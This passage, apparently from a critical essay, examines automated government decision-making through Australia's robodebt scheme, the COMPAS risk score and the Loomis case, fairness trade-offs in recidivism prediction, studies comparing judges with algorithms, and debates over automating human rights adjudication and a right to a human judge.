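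The royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which published its findings in March 2026. According to *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026), the NACC cleared four of them of corrupt conduct and found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officers of another department while they were preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015. Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during an investigation in 2017. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* adds that the NACC referred neither of them to prosecutors because there wasn't enough admissible evidence to prove an offence.

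Langford demands that critics bring evidence, but states can make that evidence hard to obtain. An Australian official misled the Ombudsman, whose job was to gather evidence about the scheme, and in the SyRI case the Dutch state withheld its risk model from the court.

### What the complaints website did

The complaints website that Langford praises but doesn't name appears to be FraudStop, which the campaign group GetUp launched in 2017. According to GetUp's *Fight back against Centrelink debt claims*, users spent less than five minutes typing in a few details and an explanation. The site then generated a formal request for review, printed it and mailed it to Centrelink. It could also send a request for help to the user's member of parliament, a complaint to the minister, and a freedom of information request for the user's Centrelink file.

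According to GetUp, more than 8,500 people used FraudStop, a respectable number for a free tool built by campaigners but fewer than one user for every fifty debts. The figure does not show how many of them won. The site sped up only the citizen's side of the process. Centrelink still took two to six months to review a debt, and each review decided only one person's case.

iTnews' *Shorten tries to fit new auto-complain plug-in to Robodebt* describes another website, #NotMyDebt, where people could publish their problems with Centrelink, and a similar one that the opposition Labor Party set up later. These sites and the thousands of complaints probably helped to keep the scandal in the news. But lawyers and courts established that the debts were invalid, and GetUp paused FraudStop once the government had conceded this.

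Carney (2026) argues in *Australian Social Services Scandals* that Australian law now handles individual social security grievances well, but that reform has failed to deal adequately with systemic harm. FraudStop had the same weakness. It made individual appeals much easier, but the problem was a rule the agency applied to everyone. A better model for Langford's "digital accountability" might be a tool that compares thousands of debt letters and detects the faulty calculation they share.

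### One mistake, hundreds of thousands of times

Better testing would have prevented many of Ontario's errors, because the software produced results its designers didn't intend. But Australia's robodebt scheme would have produced the same false debts even with flawless software, and debugging the software after an experimental phase wouldn't have made those debts lawful.

Robodebt also raises a difficulty for Langford's principle of minimising danger. Suppose an agency must make 500,000 decisions. Its clerks get 3 per cent of them wrong, for unrelated reasons, so they make about 15,000 mistakes. A program would apply one rule to everybody, and there is a 3 per cent chance that the rule is wrong in every case. The expected number of mistakes is again 15,000, but the program will make either none or 500,000. An appeals office can prepare for 15,000 mistakes, but half a million would overwhelm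 it. An agency that compared only average error rates would conclude that the clerks and the program were equally dangerous.

Deciding what counts as an error can also be hard. While the scheme was running, GetUp reported that Centrelink admitted at least 20 per cent of the letters were incorrect. A researcher could have compared that rate with the error rate of human staff and missed the larger problem, which was that averaging alone gave the government no legal basis for a debt. Some people with averaged debts had been overpaid, but the government hadn't proved it.

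Langford has a good reply to this. His principle refers to danger, which is broader than the average error rate, and a small chance of half a million false debts is plainly a danger. Repeated mistakes can also be easier to undo. Because the robodebts shared one method of calculation, officials could identify 470,000 of them and arrange refunds. SAMS could recalculate past benefits once programmers fixed a defect. Officials may be unable to find everyone a prejudiced clerk has turned away over ten years.

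Robodebt was largely a human failure, as Langford could add, because people chose the rule and kept it in place despite the warnings. But the software also contributed. A clerk could have averaged incomes with a pocket calculator, but automation made it practical to do so for 20,000 letters a week. The government also took more than four years to admit that the rule was unlawful, which delayed the benefit of software being easy to correct. An agency that wanted to follow Langford's principle would need to estimate the error rate, the worst case, and the time it would take to discover and reverse a mistake.

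### The law that provided the remedy

The international right to social security didn't produce the remedy in either country. In Ontario, a provincial auditor documented the errors and the ministry corrected them. In Australia, the robodebts were invalid under the country's own Social Security Act. The claimants in the class action alleged that the government had been negligent and had unjustly enriched itself. They later added misfeasance in public office, the claim that officials knowingly or recklessly abused their powers, according to the summary at the head of Beach's (2026) judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. Alston's report did reach the public debate, since Carney cited its warning about a "digital welfare dystopia" when he wrote about the Amato ruling.

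## Prediction and automation in courts

The benefit software in Ontario and Australia applied rules that people had written, whereas COMPAS, Langford's main example from the courts, predicts whether a person will commit another crime. The American company Northpointe, now called equivant, designed it to help corrections departments decide how to supervise and treat offenders. Many US courts then began using it for bail and sentencing.

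COMPAS draws on a defendant's criminal file and an interview. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the 137 items it covers concern needs, such as housing or drug treatment, and don't affect the risk score. The score for violent reoffending is a weighted sum of five inputs, including age, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026). Equivant keeps the weights secret.

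The judge sees a chart with three bars, which show the risk of pretrial misconduct, any new crime and a new violent crime on a scale from one to ten. The scores describe groups of similar people. According to Wisconsin's corrections department, quoted in the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence.

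### Why the literature is divided

Langford notes that researchers disagree about whether COMPAS discriminates against Black defendants. The dispute began in 2016 with ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County in Florida, where judges mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial. It checked which of 7,214 defendants were arrested for a new crime within two years, and counted every score above "low" as a prediction of rearrest.

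| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its claim of bias on the two middle rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk label. Northpointe replied that COMPAS was fair by the measure in the last row, because defendants with a higher-risk label reoffended at about the same rate in both groups.

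Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that an imperfect score can't satisfy both standards when the two groups reoffend at different rates.

Suppose there are two groups of 300 people. Half of group A will reoffend, and 40 per cent of group B. A score sorts everyone into high or low risk and is equally well calibrated for both groups, meaning that a label carries the same chance of reoffending in each. Of the people labelled high risk, 60 per cent reoffend, and of those labelled low risk, 30 per cent. The totals then only work out one way:

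| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled high risk | 200, of whom 120 reoffend | 100, of whom 60 reoffend |
| Labelled low risk | 100, of whom 30 reoffend | 200, of whom 60 reoffend |
| False alarms, among those who don't reoffend | 80 of 150 (53%) | 40 of 180 (22%) |
| Misses, among those who do | 30 of 150 (20%) | 60 of 120 (50%) |

A programmer could equalise the errors instead, so that the score is wrong about 30 per cent of reoffenders and 30 per cent of everyone else in each group. But the high-risk label would then mean different things in the two groups, because 70 per cent of the people given it would reoffend in group A and only 61 per cent in group B.

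Chouldechova's formula shows why there is no way round this:

false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends and v is the share of people rated high-risk who do. If v is the same for both groups but p differs, the groups can't have both the same false alarm rate and the same miss rate. Chouldechova also found large gaps in the error rates at a higher threshold for "higher risk" than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low.

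Much of the disagreement is therefore about which kind of fairness matters. But neither measure can show how well the scores reflect actual offending, because the data record arrests, not crimes. If the police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, a score can match the arrest figures perfectly and still exaggerate how many crimes Black defendants commit. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) warns that training on arrests can reinforce bias through feedback loops.

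Which measure matters more also depends on what judges do with the score. Suppose a higher-risk label added two years to every sentence. With ProPublica's error rates, among defendants who would never have been arrested again, Black defendants would serve about five months longer on average than white defendants. If the label instead led to a place in a treatment programme, the same false alarms would give Black defendants more help. The formula would be identical in both cases, which supports Langford's advice to examine the whole technological system.

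The dispute also supports Langford's complaint about cherry-picking. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, submitted *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* to the General Assembly in July 2025. Satterthwaite (2025) calls COMPAS the most notorious example of a biased judicial tool and repeats ProPublica's finding without Northpointe's reply. She also presents the finding as one about sentencing, although the scores came from the pretrial stage.

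### What Eric Loomis could find out

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His COMPAS scores were high on all three scales. The presentence report included the scores with a warning that they were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use them in sentencing. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five of supervision.

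Loomis argued that he couldn't check a secret formula, that COMPAS assessed him as a member of a group, and that it took his sex into account. In July 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a score that ignored sex would be inaccurate for both. ProPublica's data support this. Broward County didn't use the version of the test made for women, and 61 per cent of the men rated high risk there reoffended, but only 48 per cent of the women.

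The justices did limit how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Judges must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry written cautions, including that the weights are secret, that the scores describe groups, and that some studies have raised questions about whether they disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.

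But the court didn't require anyone to disclose the formula, and it let judges use COMPAS before Wisconsin had tested it on its own population. The justices thought it enough that Loomis could argue against the scores and check the 21 questions and answers in his report, one of which said he had been arrested 12 times. If the true number had been 11, Loomis could have corrected it, but he had no way of finding out whether the correction mattered or how much weight the formula gave his age.

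The limits are also easy to satisfy. The sentencing judge had cited the score when ruling out probation, which is close to using it to decide whether to imprison the defendant. The judge later said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that the score carried little or no weight. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

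The case was decided under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, but it raises the same issues as the international right to a fair trial. The ruling protects the right to a reasoned decision fairly well, since a judge can't simply cite the score, but it gives defendants no access to the method behind it. The result is mixed on equality between the parties. Neither side saw the formula, so the prosecution had no formal advantage. However, the prosecutor could cite a high score without explaining it, while Loomis had to rebut it without knowing how it was calculated.

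The Hague court faced a similar problem with SyRI, and the secrecy of the risk model was one reason it struck down the legislation. The Wisconsin justices responded to COMPAS's secrecy by requiring a warning to accompany its scores. One difference is that a human judge made the final decision about Loomis and had to give reasons for it, so it is more important to know how people use such scores.

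### Are judges black boxes too?

There is good evidence for Langford's claim that human judgment is a black box with its own biases. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes a study of New York City bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which simple machine learning predicted which defendants would miss their court dates better than judges did. By following the predictions, the city could also have jailed fewer people and reduced racial disparities. Another study by Arnold, Dobbie and Hull found that some judges consistently impose harsher conditions than others in comparable cases, so a defendant's freedom may depend on which judge is working that day.

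But judges may be easier to understand than the phrase "black box" suggests. In Britain, Dhami and Ayton found that they could model bail decisions with a few cues taken in a fixed order. Courts also used mechanical rules before they had risk scores. The same 2026 paper describes a place where a fixed schedule tied release to the ability to pay, so many poor defendants stayed in jail. This is the sort of automation without computers that Langford has in mind.

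Software can also be arbitrary. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* examines RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool used in Catalan prisons since 2009, for predictive multiplicity, in which models that are equally accurate overall disagree about a particular prisoner. The prisoner's risk level then depends on which model the developers happened to choose.

People and software also differ in how outsiders can check them. ProPublica could test COMPAS on thousands of cases because the software had recorded a score for each defendant. A judge's private impressions are harder to test this way, but a judge can be asked for reasons, and a higher court can overturn the decision if the reasons are bad. Both kinds of check are hard to apply when a score is secret and it is unclear whether the judge relied on it.

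In practice, courts mostly have to choose between a judge alone and a judge with a score. The most direct way to compare these is to give the judge the score in a random selection of cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the first field trial of this kind, which used the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for decisions about release before trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses a randomised trial of a pretrial score to compare a judge alone, a judge with the score, and an algorithm alone. Whether a decision to demand cash bail counted as correct depended on what the defendant would have done without it.

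The score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score, or with a large language model, made decisions less accurate. This result is hard to compare with the New York one, which it seems to contradict, because the two studies used different algorithms, places and definitions of success. The language model dates from 2024 or earlier, so the trial is weak evidence about current models.

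*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that judges in Virginia changed their sentencing when they first received risk scores but later relied on the scores less. If judges largely ignore the scores, COMPAS may have less effect, good or bad, than its supporters and critics expect.

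Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, which is a problem for all these studies. *Triage Score* (2026) tries to reduce it with a new randomised trial in Utah, where the researchers could see all the information the judges had. Even a perfect estimate would leave out much of what a fair trial protects, such as the defendant's ability to challenge the score or get an honest explanation. Results about bail also don't apply directly to sentencing, where a judge must consider what the person deserves as well as what they might do next.

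### Applying to Strasbourg

Langford suggests that JustBot could save applicants to the European Court of Human Rights from summary rejection. He doesn't say who built it, and its later history is unclear. A user named nabilouhi has a public code repository called *JustBOT* that offers help with the court's application form. It has no published release, and nothing in it connects it to the tool Langford praised.

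Similar tools exist elsewhere. Satterthwaite describes an assistant from the charity AsyLex that drafts asylum seekers' complaints to UN bodies, and a Nigerian service that gives free legal first aid over WhatsApp in three local languages. Many of these projects depend on grants and have found no lasting funding. She adds that new ways to complain are futile if the institutions can't handle the complaints. This is a problem for Langford's call for "digital weapons", because the court in Strasbourg already has a large backlog, and software that makes applying easier could add to it.

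The court itself may then turn to automation. In *Automating International Human Rights Adjudication in Strasbourg and Beyond* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Veronika Fikfak and Laurence Helfer favour software that digitises documents, applies simple registration rules such as time limits, and groups similar complaints. They reject software that predicts whether a state has violated the treaty.

One of their reasons is that human rights courts are a last resort whose decisions are almost always final, so nobody will correct a mistake. Another is that these courts treat the treaties as living instruments and sometimes extend protection to new situations, while an algorithm trained on past judgments tends to repeat them. The algorithm may also learn mostly about the states that appear most often in the data, as Ukraine did in early studies of the Strasbourg court.

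JURI SAYS is software that predicts judgments of the European Court of Human Rights from the text of pending cases and compares its predictions with the results. Its makers oppose using machine learning to decide human rights cases, according to COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law. The makers include Masha Medvedeva, whose earlier work Langford cites to show that prediction is improving.

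Fikfak and Helfer would let software make recommendations if human decision-makers are free to reject them. Their own evidence suggests this safeguard is weak. People tend to defer to a machine's advice when they should doubt it and sometimes reject it when it is right, and training and warnings do little to change this. Wisconsin's written cautions therefore probably do little either. Fikfak and Helfer's stronger proposal is that the court should tell the parties which kind of tool it used on a substantive decision and whether it accepted, changed or rejected the recommendation. Loomis would have learned more from this than from a general warning, though he still wouldn't have learned the formula.

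### Should people have a right to a human judge?

Satterthwaite goes further and argues that the guarantee of an independent and impartial tribunal includes a right to a human judge. Article 14 doesn't mention humans, and she cites no court decision that has read it this way, so this is her interpretation and not settled law. The judges she consulted agreed that AI must never make the final decision.

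Some of them said that family cases need human understanding, or that only a human verdict respects the dignity of a person accused of a crime. In 2025 Pakistan's Supreme Court tied the legitimacy of justice to the belief that "a fellow human has truly listened". Others told her that AI can't reason and so can't give reasoned decisions. This is the weakest of the arguments, since a language model can easily write reasons. It is hard to know whether those reasons produced the result, but that is also true of judges.

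Her argument from independence is more persuasive. Whoever controls the software can influence every case at once, without pressuring judges one by one. She reports that in China, AI tools monitor judges' decisions and reward them for conforming to the model's output. As with robodebt, the danger is that one person's choice is applied everywhere. A biased judge can also do a lot of damage, but only in that judge's own cases.

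The main argument against an absolute right to human adjudication is that delay causes harm. Brazil has over 80 million cases awaiting judgment, and about a third of the world's prisoners haven't yet been tried. If software could decide some disputes sooner and more accurately, insisting on a human would harm the people the right is meant to protect. That harm would matter under Langford's principle of minimising danger. Satterthwaite accepts that faster courts may justify some risks, but says that people with small claims should not have to give up human adjudication, because the money may matter a great deal to them.

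A compromise would let software make the first decision in simple disputes and give anyone who objects a full hearing before a judge. The judge would have to reconsider the case, not just approve the software's answer. Satterthwaite points out that checking the output properly can take as long as doing the work, which removes much of the reason for automating it.

Language models make this problem more common, because judges can use them without any official decision to automate. By 2025 judges were using AI to summarise evidence, research the law, and draft routine orders and parts of opinions. In a 2023 UNESCO survey that Satterthwaite cites, up to 44 per cent of judicial staff had used AI at work, but only 9 per cent said their organisation had issued guidelines.
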